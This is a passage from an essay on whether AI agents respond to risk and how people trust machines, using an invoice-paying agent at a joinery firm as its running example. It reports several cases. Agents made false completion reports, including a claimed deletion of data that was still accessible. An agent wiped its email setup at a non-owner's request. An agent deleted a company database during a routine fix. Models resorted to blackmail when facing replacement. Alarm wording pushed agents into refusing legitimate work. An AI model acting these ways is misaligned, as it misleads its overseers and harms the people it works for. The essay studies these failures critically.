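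These were even bets with stated odds. An invoice comes with no stated odds, and the main concern is a large but unlikely loss. Mikaelson and colleagues say their method does not yet cover such cases. The newest models they tested are also newer than any that Wang, Mohamadi or Kalai tested, so these studies don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still guess when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

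### Evidence that confidence does steer behaviour

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that a model's confidence affects what it does, though the penalty studies might suggest otherwise. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen a thousand factual questions with four possible answers each, first without the option to abstain and then with it. A model's confidence the first time predicted whether it would abstain the second time. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the other explanations they tried, such as the topic of the question.

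A prediction could still be a coincidence, so Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity directly. They first recorded that activity on 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it was less confident, and took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it worked through other questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. So something inside the model works like confidence and affects whether it answers.

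They also found that neither the confidence a model states in words nor the probabilities it assigns to its answers capture all the information inside it. This complicates the results of Wang and colleagues, who relied on stated confidence. A model that states 51 per cent confidence and answers anyway may be ignoring its own estimate, or it may be reporting it badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

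The instructions differed here too. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In the last part of the experiment, they told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it fell below a given threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of the questions even when the threshold was 10 per cent. With four options, a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, which is above that threshold, so there was no reason to abstain on any of them.

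### Wording moves models more than stakes do

That 47 per cent figure comes from *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026). A model may abstain because the stakes are high or because somebody has mentioned abstaining, and Moon, an independent researcher, set out to separate these two reasons, which earlier work had mixed together. Moon gave 12 versions of four small open models Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 75 per cent, and they abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent.

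With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were already abstaining on more than nine questions in ten, so abstention could not have risen much. Without the line, it had plenty of room to rise but fell by 5.5 points. Models sometimes declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. One model did this on 40 per cent of the questions.

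Moon also gave the models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, reached 0.46 and 0.31. Yet when those two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold still changed their abstention rate by only about 3 points. As with the boxes in Wu and colleagues' study, a model could apply the rule to a number it was given without applying it to its own confidence.

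Moon's result doesn't extend to the leading systems, because none of the models tested had more than 32 billion parameters, and the much larger ones tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more at stricter thresholds. But it does weaken the common inference that a model that abstains more has become sensitive to risk. If a company reports that its model now abstains on far more questions, that may be the reason, or the company may have found a phrase that makes the model say "I abstain".

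Agents with tools seem to have a similar weakness. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) compares two ways of telling an agent that a lawsuit requires certain records to be kept, one with an explicit warning about the risk and one with the same facts but no warning. DeepSeek V4 Pro held back in all seven cases with the warning and in none of the seven without it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same tendency, though seven cases are too few to be sure about them, and the effect did not reliably appear in a second setting. Telling agents to put caution first also had an effect. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly held back on about 10 per cent of tasks before that instruction and on 86 per cent after it.

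An agent of this kind might overlook the danger in a fraudster's email that contains new bank details and a friendly note, because the email doesn't mention fraud. Somebody who wanted to hurt the joinery firm could also fill a message about genuine invoices with alarming language so that the agent stopped paying anybody.

### Putting the penalty into training

If models guess because training rewarded guessing, developers could change the reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Mohamadi and colleagues changed it to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a mistake, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation.

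The first test used Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the trained model almost never abstained and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With penalties between 1 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2 per cent. The model abstained on 5 to 10 per cent of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95 per cent of the harder ones, so these penalties had not made it abstain indiscriminately. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

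In the run with a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97 per cent of even the easy puzzles after about 80 steps of training. By step 300 it abstained on only 10 per cent of the easy puzzles, but still on nearly all the hard ones. It seems to have learned first that mistakes were heavily penalised, and only later which puzzles it could solve.

On competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, the effect was milder. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent, but the model then abstained on about a third of the problems. The model trained with the penalty scores higher only if a wrong answer loses more than about 3 points. If wrong answers lose nothing, it scores about 0.63 per problem, against 0.89 for the model trained without the penalty. If they lose 10 points, it scores about 0.35, against −0.25.

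The penalty for wrong answers has to be large enough to change the model's behaviour, and the right size changes as the model learns. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The model initially got about 70 per cent right, so by the λ / (1 + λ) rule abstaining should have become the better choice at a penalty of about 2.3. When the penalty was slightly above that, the model kept answering, and within 40 steps it was accurate enough for answering to be the better choice again. At four times that penalty, it needed to be right 90 per cent of the time for answering to be the better choice, but it never got beyond 80.

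Reinforced Hesitation gives each model a fixed degree of caution, which is not enough to count as responding to risk. A model trained with a penalty of 10 is cautious even on questions where a mistake would be harmless. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model under varying penalties, telling it which one applied each time. Its caution increased with the penalty, but only weakly, and it did worse than the separate models. The owner of the joinery firm could instead send large invoices to a cautious model and small ones to a less cautious one, but then she, or whoever wrote the software, would be the one responding to the stakes.

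The method is also relevant to the argument that only an agent with something to lose can be careful. The penalty is a number that a training program uses to adjust the model. Nobody takes anything away from the model when it makes a mistake. It still abstains on hard puzzles after training ends, when it has no score left to protect.

### When somebody else would be harmed

Losing points in a quiz is a poor substitute for harm to a person. A model that does not respond to a penalty of 100 points might stop if it understood that its action would injure someone.

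But an agent that understands the harm might still cause it. Suppose the invoice agent tells the owner that paying a doubtful invoice could cheat a real supplier, and then pays one. GPT-5-nano behaved similarly when it reported 51 per cent confidence and still answered. A person who calls a payment harmful and makes it anyway is callous or weak-willed, and other people would think worse of him for having known. It's less clear what to say about a model, because its assessment and its action may come from separate requests that have little to do with each other. Either way, someone deciding whether to use the invoice agent can't rely on its answer about whether paying a suspicious invoice would be wrong, and needs to send it one to see what it does.

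*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a test of agents whose mistakes could affect other people. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to cause trouble for six agents that had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. One of the Kimi agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, asked Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. After she kept pressing, it offered to reset its entire email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reset the setup and lost access to its mail.

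Ash did respond to risk to some extent. It looked for milder solutions first, described the drastic one as drastic and asked for confirmation twice. But it asked Natalie, who had nothing to lose, when the email account belonged to Chris's agent and Chris had not been consulted. An agent that takes care in proportion to the harm can still fail if it is wrong about who would be harmed. An invoice agent could make the same mistake by writing back to the fraudster to ask whether the new bank details were correct.

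The reset may not have protected the secret either. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had finished a task but the state of the system contradicted the report. In one case, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. This weakens the argument that an agent is preferable because it has no job to protect and so no reason to hide its mistakes. These agents gave false reports without needing that motive, and an owner who believes such a report is no better off than if the agent had lied to protect itself.

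The agents were also timid where boldness would have been harmless. Even when told to act on their own, they mostly asked their owners for detailed instructions. One agent, told to check its email and reply when appropriate, kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to measure how common they are. They also ignored the software's own security advice against letting strangers talk to an agent. But the agent that wiped PocketOS's database two months later was doing a routine task, and nobody was trying to trick it. Deleting a storage volume to fix a login problem is far out of proportion to the fault. A person who did that would probably have known that the volume might matter to somebody, and the agent's model could very likely have pointed this out if asked.

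### Estimating, responding and having a stake

How well a model estimates risk depends heavily on the subject. On graduate-level science questions, some models' stated confidence is off by less than 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to be useful. On the hardest exam questions, stated confidence can be nearly useless. None of these studies measured how well a model can judge whether an invoice is genuine, and the owner would be unwise to assume that its confidence is as accurate there as on the science questions.

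Present AI systems do respond to risk, but this is their weaker ability. The leading models of late 2025 abstained more often when mistakes carried larger penalties, and the leading models of mid-2026 handled simple bets almost perfectly. But they were bad at acting on doubts about their own answers by as much as the stakes required, and a warning label or a change of phrasing often affected their behavior more than a tenfold increase in the penalty. The complaint that machines have no sense of risk is therefore partly right if it is about responding to risk. The evidence is a poor fit for the usual explanation, that machines have nothing to lose. GPT-4o became far more careful when asked for its answer, confidence and decision separately, and the Qwen models did so when trained with a different reward, though neither change gave the models anything to lose.

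Experiments like these can't show whether an AI system has a stake. A model that ignores a penalty of 100 points might still have plenty to lose, because the points buy nothing. A bored bookkeeper might likewise guess his way through a training quiz. Even perfect responses to the penalty wouldn't show that a model has a stake, since a rule that holds every payment above £5,000 also responds to stakes, though crudely, and nobody thinks it has anything to lose.

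Mikaelson and colleagues came closer to the question by varying who would receive the winnings. The prizes, which included money and computer chips, went to a human user in some gambles, to another model in others, and to the model itself in the rest. Even if a model gambled more carefully with its own chips than with a user's money, it might have nothing of its own to protect. People guard their own property more carefully than other people's, and the model could have picked up that habit from their writing. Models that resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement could also have picked up that behavior from human writing. To find out whether an AI system can lose anything, researchers would need a reason, independent of its choices, to think that things can go well or badly for it.

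## How people trust and rely on machines in experiments

People may trust an AI system less because they assume it can't lose anything, whether or not that is true. To test this, researchers would have to vary what an adviser, a pilot or a program stands to lose while keeping everything else the same. Few studies come close to doing this, and the closest are about flying, where the pilot normally shares the passengers' danger.

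### Pilots who stay on the ground

A pilot on board will probably die in a crash that kills the passengers, but a pilot flying the same aircraft from the ground will not. Joslin explains in *Remote pilots and 'shared fates'* that aviation researchers describe the remote pilot as lacking a "shared fate" with the passengers. The remote pilot still has a salary, a reputation and a conscience, so moving to the ground removes only one part of the pilot's stake in a safe flight, though the largest.

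Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine flights with a pilot in the cockpit, a pilot on the ground or only a computer. Participants rated their comfort, trust and willingness to fly from −3 to +3. The pilot in the cockpit got positive ratings, while the remote pilot and the computer got negative ratings that were almost the same. This is what one would expect if passengers wanted a pilot whose own life was at risk too. If they had mainly wanted a human with a career and a conscience, they should have rated the remote pilot higher than the computer.

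A pilot on the ground also differs from one on board in other ways. The radio link might fail, the pilot cannot feel the aircraft shake, and hardly anyone has flown on an airliner controlled from the ground. Rice and colleagues did not separate these worries from the fact that the pilot is not in danger.

A NASA experiment casts some doubt on the shared-danger explanation. In *Public Trust and Acceptance for Concepts of Remotely Operated Urban Air Mobility* (Chancey and Politowicz, 2020), 200 people in the United States each read one of five descriptions of an air taxi. On a scale up to 100, trust in the pilot averaged 67.7 when the pilot was on board and 57.4 when a remote pilot did all the flying. Intention to use the taxi averaged 55.6 with the pilot on board and 46.7 with the remote pilot. But when automation on the aircraft helped the remote pilot, intention was 56.6, about as high as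 with a pilot on board, even though the remote pilot would still survive a crash. Perhaps the automation reassured people who were worried about the radio link. Each group had only about 40 people, so these averages are too imprecise to settle the matter.

Another study, described in Aerospace America, found that 77 per cent of participants thought they could be persuaded to fly in an air taxi if a pilot or a flight attendant came along. A flight attendant shares the danger but can't fly the aircraft, so the result seems to favour the shared-danger explanation. However, participants also feared other passengers and mentioned sexual assault many times, so they may have wanted the attendant for protection.

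Joslin doubts that the public fully understands shared fate, and worries more about what its absence does to pilots. In accident transcripts from American military drones, the crews sound oddly detached. "Okay, I think it just fell out of the sky," one crew member says. According to Joslin, remote pilots fly less aggressively when the ground station imitates the aircraft's motion. The motion makes them more careful even though it doesn't put them in danger. Sharing the danger also fails to protect passengers from a pilot who wants to die, as in the Germanwings crash. Joslin thinks someone on the ground could conceivably have prevented that crash.

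### Better odds from people than from chance

Baier held that people who trust can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Economists have tried to measure how much people will pay to avoid betrayal. *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes an experiment in which a player could keep a sure $10 or take a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, an anonymous partner decided the result. A fair partner left both of them with $15, while a partner who betrayed the player took $22 and left the player $8. In another version, chance decided the result, and the possible payoffs for both people stayed the same.

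Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each player for the lowest probability of getting the $15 at which they would take the gamble. If the real probability was lower, the player kept the $10. Players could not gain by giving a false answer, because it affected only whether they gambled and did not change the odds.

The gamble offers a gain of $5 against a loss of $2, so by Coleman's condition it is worth taking when the probability of the good result is above about 29 per cent. Players required a probability of 32 per cent on average when chance decided the result, close to that threshold, but 54 per cent when a person decided it. For a player who is otherwise indifferent to risk, the higher figure makes sense only if getting $8 from a cheat feels as bad as getting about $4 by bad luck. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland,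 Turkey and the United States were also less willing to take a risk when it came from another person rather than from chance.

Some players may have named the share of decent people they hoped for rather than the lowest share they would accept. If the figures measure a dislike of betrayal, they count against the idea that people hold back from machines because machines have nothing to lose. A random draw has nothing to lose either, and players accepted worse odds from it than from a person. On this reading, they were wary of a partner who could make $7 by cheating them. An invoice agent that wants nothing has no such temptation, so on this evidence people might find it easier to rely on than a bookkeeper.

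### Whether a program can betray anyone

People can dislike being betrayed, even by an object. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes a study in which Koehler and Gershoff offered people a choice of two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious crash had a 2 per cent chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have lived. The second air bag nearly halved the risk, but only 32.6 per cent of people chose it. The others seem to have hated the thought of being killed by the thing meant to protect them, even though an air bag has no motives.

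Kormylo then tested whether people feel the same way about an algorithm. In an investment game with real payments, 275 people played 40 rounds, each time either deciding for themselves how much to invest or using an adviser. Some had a human adviser and others an algorithm, but the same program produced all the advice. One group heard that the adviser might occasionally make an accidental error, another that it might occasionally act in its own interest, and a third heard neither warning.

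The warning about self-interest reduced use of the human adviser by roughly 16 per cent, while the warning about errors made almost no difference. People did not use the algorithm less when they heard that it might be self-interested. Those who avoided the human adviser earned about $2.15 less, a loss of nearly 20 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but a second experiment, with students, found a similar loss of $2.13 and a 12 per cent fall in use of the human adviser. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the published article on this research, concludes that people showed no aversion to betrayal by an algorithm.

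The participants may not have believed or even understood the warning, because it isn't obvious what it would mean for an algorithm to decide in its own interest. The groups also averaged fewer than 50 people, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, participants gave up on the human adviser, whereas the popular complaint would lead one to expect them to give up on the adviser without a conscience or a reputation.

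People are warier of a machine when it plays against them. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decisions. People who knew this cooperated less and offered less money, and both sides ended up worse off. They held back because they expected ChatGPT to be less fair than a human player and to pursue its own interests, which doesn't fit the complaint either. Perhaps people see an algorithm as neutral when it advises them but as trying to win when it plays against them.

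Trust games are hard to interpret when a program plays the trustee. In the usual game, one player sends money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to send back. Sending money back is a sign of trustworthiness because the trustee would have liked to keep it. Everett and colleagues point out that AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do, so a program that returns half may have given up nothing. Players may also wonder whether money the program keeps goes to another person, to the company that made the program or to nobody, and they have reason to treat these cases differently.

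Another experiment suggests that people care more about whether an adviser seems to care than about what it can lose. According to PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, people generally preferred investment advice from their partner to advice from an AI. Feeling that the adviser cared about their finances mattered more to them than its ability to analyse data, roughly as Baier's account would predict. But people were less reluctant to take the AI's advice when it was simply given a name, even though a name doesn't give a program good will or anything to lose.

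### What a direct test would need

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026. The experiments on accountability differ in who makes the decision, who takes the blame and how the human users get paid. None of them varies what an AI adviser would lose by giving bad advice.

Researchers could turn the invoice example into such an experiment. Volunteers would go through two hundred invoices with an adviser that recommends paying or holding each one. They would lose real money on every fraud they paid, but could spend a little to check an invoice first. Some volunteers would have a bookkeeper as their adviser and others a program, and both would give the same recommendations. Half of each group would be told that the adviser loses £50 for every fraud it misses. The researchers would have to decide what it means for a program to lose £50. They might deduct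 the money from the program's computing budget, and they would need to ask the volunteers afterwards whether they thought the program had really lost anything.

The researchers would also have to control what the volunteers believe about the adviser's accuracy. Someone who hears that a bookkeeper is fined for his mistakes will reasonably expect him to make fewer of them, and may check his work less for that reason alone. So the researchers should tell some volunteers that the adviser is right 97 times in 100, whether or not he is fined. If the fine still makes those volunteers check less, they care about the adviser having something to lose, apart from how accurate he is. If the fine affects only volunteers who don't know the accuracy, they are treating it as a sign of accuracy, and a good record could replace it. The studies of remote pilots can't separate these explanations, because people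 may have thought that a pilot on the ground would fly worse.

### When delegation makes people less honest

A machine that can't be blamed may also change how the person using it behaves. Irlenbusch reports that a 2025 *Nature* paper by Köbis and colleagues found that delegating to AI can make people more dishonest. People were more likely to ask for dishonest behaviour when they could train the AI on examples or set it a goal, because neither method made their intentions clear. The owner of the joinery firm probably wouldn't tell a clerk to cheat the hauliers, but she might tell an agent to keep haulage costs as low as possible and not ask how.

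Other experiments that Irlenbusch describes suggest why this is tempting. Hüholt and Szech gave people moral choices that affected real donations, and they handed these choices to an AI more often than to another person. Feier and colleagues found that people punished someone less for a bad financial result if he had delegated the task to a machine that failed. Delegating to another person did not reduce the punishment in the same way. Everett and colleagues also cite a simulated drone strike in which people themselves felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI helped them.

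Critics who say machines have nothing to lose mostly worry that the machine will be careless, but these experiments suggest that the person using it may become careless too, mainly about harm to others. If the agent sends £20,000 to a fraudster, the owner loses the money whether or not anyone blames her, so she still has a strong reason to prevent it. But if the agent squeezes the hauliers, they bear the cost, and fear of blame may have been one of the few things restraining her. An employee may still get some of the blame, as the clerk with 18 seconds per invoice did, but that gives the owner no reason to behave better.

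### What people say and what they do

Everett and colleagues cite a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half of whom said they were willing to trust AI. Respondents were more willing to trust healthcare AI than generative AI, which produces text and images, or AI used to manage staff. Answers like these are good evidence of how people use the word "trust", but they don't reliably predict how people will behave when an AI system gives them advice.

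Part of the problem is that some questionnaires measure what people believe about a system, others measure whether they would depend on it, and many measure both. One widely used scale combines agreement with "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into one score. Someone who thinks the invoice agent is very accurate but its makers are dishonest could get the same middling score as someone who has no opinion of either.

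People also rely on systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Everett and colleagues report that people are more likely to trust AI when a demanding task leaves them less attention to spare, and that anxiety about new technology leads some people to avoid systems they say they trust. People are also less likely to find an AI's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. Someone may also have no choice but to rely on a system. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) mentions such "reliance without trust". Its review of 1,156 empirical articles found that the research was still mostly exploratory, which makes it hard to say in general when trust leads to reliance.

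Even an accurate measure of reliance would not show whether people rely on a system at the right times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for experiments that had measured this directly by counting how often people accepted wrong advice (over-reliance) or rejected right advice (under-reliance). Of 729 search results, 22 qualified. In most of these experiments, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then decided whether to change their answer. Researchers could then tell whether someone had learned from good advice or would have been right anyway.

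Suppose an AI recommends paying all 100 invoices in a test, and 10 of them are fraudulent. One volunteer accepts every recommendation and is right 90 times. Another rejects five of the frauds but also nine genuine invoices, and is right 86 times. The first volunteer scores higher despite never distinguishing a good recommendation from a bad one. If each fraud paid costs £20,000 and each genuine invoice held back costs £20, the first volunteer loses £200,000 and the second about £100,000. Both might well give the same answer if asked how much they trust the AI.

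Researchers have had mixed success in helping people tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which such attempts helped, five in which they did harm and six in which they had no clear effect. In 20 of the 22 studies the participants were novices, and in seven the AI was simulated, so professionals who use a real system every day might do better or worse.

Everett and colleagues warn that evidence about how much people trust AI does not show how much they should. Experiments can show that people over-rely on a system, but only because the researchers already know which answers are right, whereas the owner of the joinery firm has no list of correct answers for her own invoices. Experiments can also show that ordinary people find it natural to speak of trusting a machine. But even if every business owner in the country trusted the invoice agent, that would not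 be evidence that it could spot a forged email.

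## Deciding what to delegate to a machine that bears no loss

The owner of the joinery firm doesn't need to define trust to decide whether to hand the invoices over to the agent. She mainly needs to know how often it gets an invoice wrong, how much a mistake costs and how much it would cost to catch one.

Leave fraud aside for a moment and consider ordinary errors, such as paying a bill twice. Suppose an error costs the firm £300 on average. Checking an invoice takes the owner just under five minutes, which is worth £2, and catches 90 per cent of errors. If q is the agent's error rate, a check is worth making when

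q × 0.9 × 300 > 2

which works out as q > 0.0074, or about one error in every 135 invoices. If the agent gets 1 invoice in 100 wrong, checking all two hundred costs £400 a month and prevents £540 of losses. If it gets 1 in 200 wrong, the same £400 prevents only £270, so she should leave the invoices alone. Like Coleman's condition for placing trust, this rule has no term for what the trustee loses.

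If every invoice is equally likely to be wrong, checking half of them is never the best choice, because if one check is worthwhile, they all are. Baudin (2017) describes how the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming applied this idea to factories in 1986. Deming thought that inspecting samples of incoming parts wasted money, and proposed a threshold for choosing between inspecting no parts and inspecting all of them.

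A cheap check is poor value if it catches few errors. The clerk who spends 18 seconds on each invoice costs about 12.5p a check at the owner's hourly rate. If he catches 5 per cent of errors, his checks are worth their cost only when the error rate is above 0.83 per cent, which makes them slightly worse value than the owner's careful checks. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a far more serious case, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The test driver had completed the route more than 70 times, and the car alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. American investigators named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's safety culture. Few people could keep watching closely after 70 uneventful trips, and 0.2 seconds is too little time for anyone to do much.

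### Where the missing stake comes in

To apply the rule, the owner needs an error rate. She has some reason to expect a new bookkeeper to be careful before he has paid a single bill, because he fears losing his job. That reason is weak, since fear doesn't make anyone competent, but she doesn't have even that with the agent, so she has to get its error rate from testing.

To be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.74 per cent, she would have to see it process about 403 invoices without a mistake. That would take two months and cost her about £806 in checks, or roughly £400 a month. If a bookkeeper's stake and references would let her skip those checks, she could pay him up to £400 a month more than the agent costs during that time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) similarly observe in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that close monitoring can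 make a human the cheaper choice for tasks where failure would be serious.

But a machine is much easier to test than a person. No bookkeeper would agree to process last year's 2,400 invoices as part of a job interview, but the owner could run the agent on all of them in an afternoon, with payments switched off, and compare its decisions with what she actually paid.

An average error rate doesn't show the owner whether an agent fails predictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that two years of progress in capability had made them only slightly more reliable. One of its measures is consistency, which scores each task (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. Suppose two agents both get 90 per cent of invoices right. The first succeeds nine times in ten on any invoice, so it scores 0.64. The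 second always succeeds on typed invoices and always fails on handwritten ones, which make up a tenth of the total, so it scores 1. The owner should prefer the second, because she can pay the handwritten bills herself and leave the rest unchecked.

### Where the rule breaks down

The average cost of an error is misleading when a few errors cost far more than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that this is common with AI agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but sometimes catastrophic. Suppose the agent gets 1 invoice in 200 wrong, and that 99 of every 100 errors cost £100 while the other sends £20,000 to a fraudster. The average error costs £299, so the rule gives almost the same answer as before. But the owner would see about 12 errors a year and would wait eight years, on average, for a £20,000 one. Until then, she would think that errors cost £100 each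 and that checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 2.2 per cent.

Even if she knew the true average, losing £20,000 at once would be worse than losing £100 two hundred times, because she might be unable to pay wages. Testing can't rule out such a loss either. To be 95 per cent confident that such a fraud succeeds on fewer than 1 invoice in 20,000, she would need to see about 60,000 invoices go through without one, which would take her firm 25 years. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate limit, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would get a good average. The owner can similarly cap how much money can leave the account, which limits her loss whether or not anyone knows the error rate.

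Some errors also can't be undone. If the agent overpays the timber merchant by £300, the merchant can take it off the next bill, but a fraudster won't return the money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want tighter limits on actions such as making a trade, deleting a database or sending an email than on drafting the email or flagging a database entry. The owner could let the agent prepare payments to new accounts and have the bank hold them for a day, which leaves time to catch a mistake before the money is sent. An agent whose whole job is to send money will do irreversible things much more often than AI agents do on average. The software company Cosmic JS reports figures from Anthropic in which only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, but about half of all the actions counted were software engineering and only 4 per cent were finance and accounting.

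The decision to delegate should be reversible too. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, recommends recording error rates, time spent on review and how often reviewers pass bad work, and using these figures to decide how much to delegate. It warns that organisations under pressure tend to delegate more and more. Taking work back from an agent won't cause the offence it might with a bookkeeper, but after a year or two, nobody at the firm may remember how to do the work.

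The rule also treats each error as a separate accident, although copies of the same software tend to fail together. An error rate of 1 in 200 could mean one bad payment every month, or two hundred in a single month after a faulty update. Inspecting samples makes sense in the second case, because if an update misdirects a third of the payments, the owner will almost certainly find out by checking the first 20. Using a second AI agent to check the first may help less than she expects. If each agent misses one fraud in ten, independently of the other, both will miss only about one in a hundred. If they run on the same model, a forgery that fools one will probably fool the other, and together they could miss nearly one in ten.

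Finally, a tested error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. Rabanser and colleagues rerun tasks after small changes, such as a new date format. This might show that an agent misreads 03/04 as 4 March after a haulier changes its billing software. They don't test deliberate attacks. A fraudster looks for cases the tests left out, so the owner needs some protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, such as ringing the supplier on a number from an old invoice rather than the one in the email.

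### One decision, or ten thousand

The company that sells the agent makes its design choices for thousands of customers at once, and this can change how much risk seems right to take. A machine that can't be responsible for its own choices makes them on behalf of humans, but it is often unclear whether it stands in for the user, who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who control many machines together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem.

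In Thoma's main example, a computer runs a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second choice saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

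Now suppose a designer must decide a hundred of these cases in advance, all in the same way. Always taking the certain option saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100. Always taking the certain option now looks unreasonable, because it almost certainly saves fewer people. Thoma concludes that a machine standing in for individual coordinators should sometimes be risk-averse, while one standing in for its designers should be risk-neutral. Engineers normally build machines to get the best average result, so they have in effect adopted the designers' perspective, mostly without discussing it.

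The joinery firm could face a similar choice. The timber merchant offers to take £19,000 now instead of £20,000 on delivery, but there is a 4 per cent chance that it will go bust before delivering. Accepting would gain the firm £200 on average (0.96 × £1,000 − 0.04 × £19,000). The owner might still refuse, because losing £19,000 could put her out of business. If the seller's customers accepted ten thousand such offers from different merchants, together they would gain about £2 million, with almost no chance of an overall loss.

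The owner is cautious partly because £19,000 matters more to a firm that is about to run out of money. A designer could allow for that by counting the harm to each firm instead of the pounds. Thoma chose an example about lives to exclude this explanation, since the third life saved matters as much as the first. But the money example also shows a problem with looking only at the total, because about 400 firms would lose £19,000 each and the other firms' gains would not help them. The total gives an individual owner a good reason to accept the gamble only if somebody spreads the losses across the firms, as an insurer would.

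Thoma's calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If a housing slump bankrupted all the merchants together in one year out of 25, the ten thousand firms would gain £10 million in each of the other 24 years and lose £190 million in that one. The average is the same, but a gain is no longer nearly certain. Designers of software that fails everywhere at once therefore have a weaker case for ignoring risk.

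For small, frequent decisions, the user and the designer may both want a risk-neutral agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a single coin toss that could win them $1,000 or lose them $750, but more would agree to a hundred tosses. A hundred tosses gain $12,500 on average, with about a 7 per cent chance of losing money overall. The owner's £80 invoices are like the hundred tosses, so she can reasonably want a risk-neutral agent for those and a cautious one for the £20,000 bills.

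Where the two views conflict, Thoma thinks that either choice has drawbacks. If designers build cautious self-driving cars because individual owners would want them, more people may die overall, and it would seem unfair to blame the designers for the total number of deaths. It would also seem unfair to blame a driver if her car was designed to be risk-neutral and took a gamble she would never have taken. This makes it harder to divide responsibility between a seller and its customers. If the seller of the invoice agent had set it to accept every early-payment discount, and gave customers no way to change that, the seller would struggle to justify leaving the joinery firm with the £19,000 loss.

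### Whose attitude to risk

In their three reports for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways of thinking about an AI agent. It can be a proxy, which represents the user and should take the risks she would take, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose developers should set, or at least limit, its attitude to risk so that it gets good results. An agent that negotiates with hauliers in the owner's name is more like a proxy, and one that only pays bills is more like a tool.

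Copying a user's attitude to risk is hard because people don't have a stable one. The same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and people's choices in hypothetical bets are a poor guide to what they do with real money. Clatterbuck and colleagues found that people's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks are more reliable. They suggest that sorting users into a few broad classes may work better than copying each one closely, and compare this to a menu of investment funds. For example, $10,000 invested in 1970 in a conservative portfolio from the broker Charles Schwab would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014, with a maximum loss of 14 per cent. In an aggressive portfolio, it would have grown to about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44 per cent.

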